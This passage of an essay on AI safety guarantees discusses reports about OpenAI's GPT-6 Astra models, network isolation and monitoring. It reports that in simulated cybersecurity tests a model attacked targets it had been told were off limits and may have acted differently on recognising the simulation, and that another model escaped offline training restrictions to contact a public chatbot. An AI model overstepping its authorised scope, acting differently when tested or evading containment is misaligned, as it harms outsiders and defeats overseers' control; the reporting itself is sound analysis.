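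Tests of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that telling an agent what is allowed may not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests it attacked simulated targets even after the testers told it that anything not on the list was off limits. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

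None of this counts against formal guarantees, because the reports about GPT-6.1 describe internal tests and a company's own standard, not a proof with a stated δ. OpenAI's decision does resemble returning NSF, since the company kept its earlier model in use when the new one failed a check. But it could do so only because someone had thought to test for scope, and a harm that nobody had thought to test for would not have stopped the release.

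OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. A model could improve the quality of its work in this way and still take actions nobody authorised.

Bloomberg also reports that, after a pause, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. This barrier protects against harms nobody has listed, because an agent that can't reach a hospital's computers can't damage them in any way, foreseen or not. It also rules out every task that needs the internet, and it protects outsiders only as long as the model can't get round it. OpenAI had ordered the pause after an incident on 20 September, when a different model that was supposed to train offline got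 round the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
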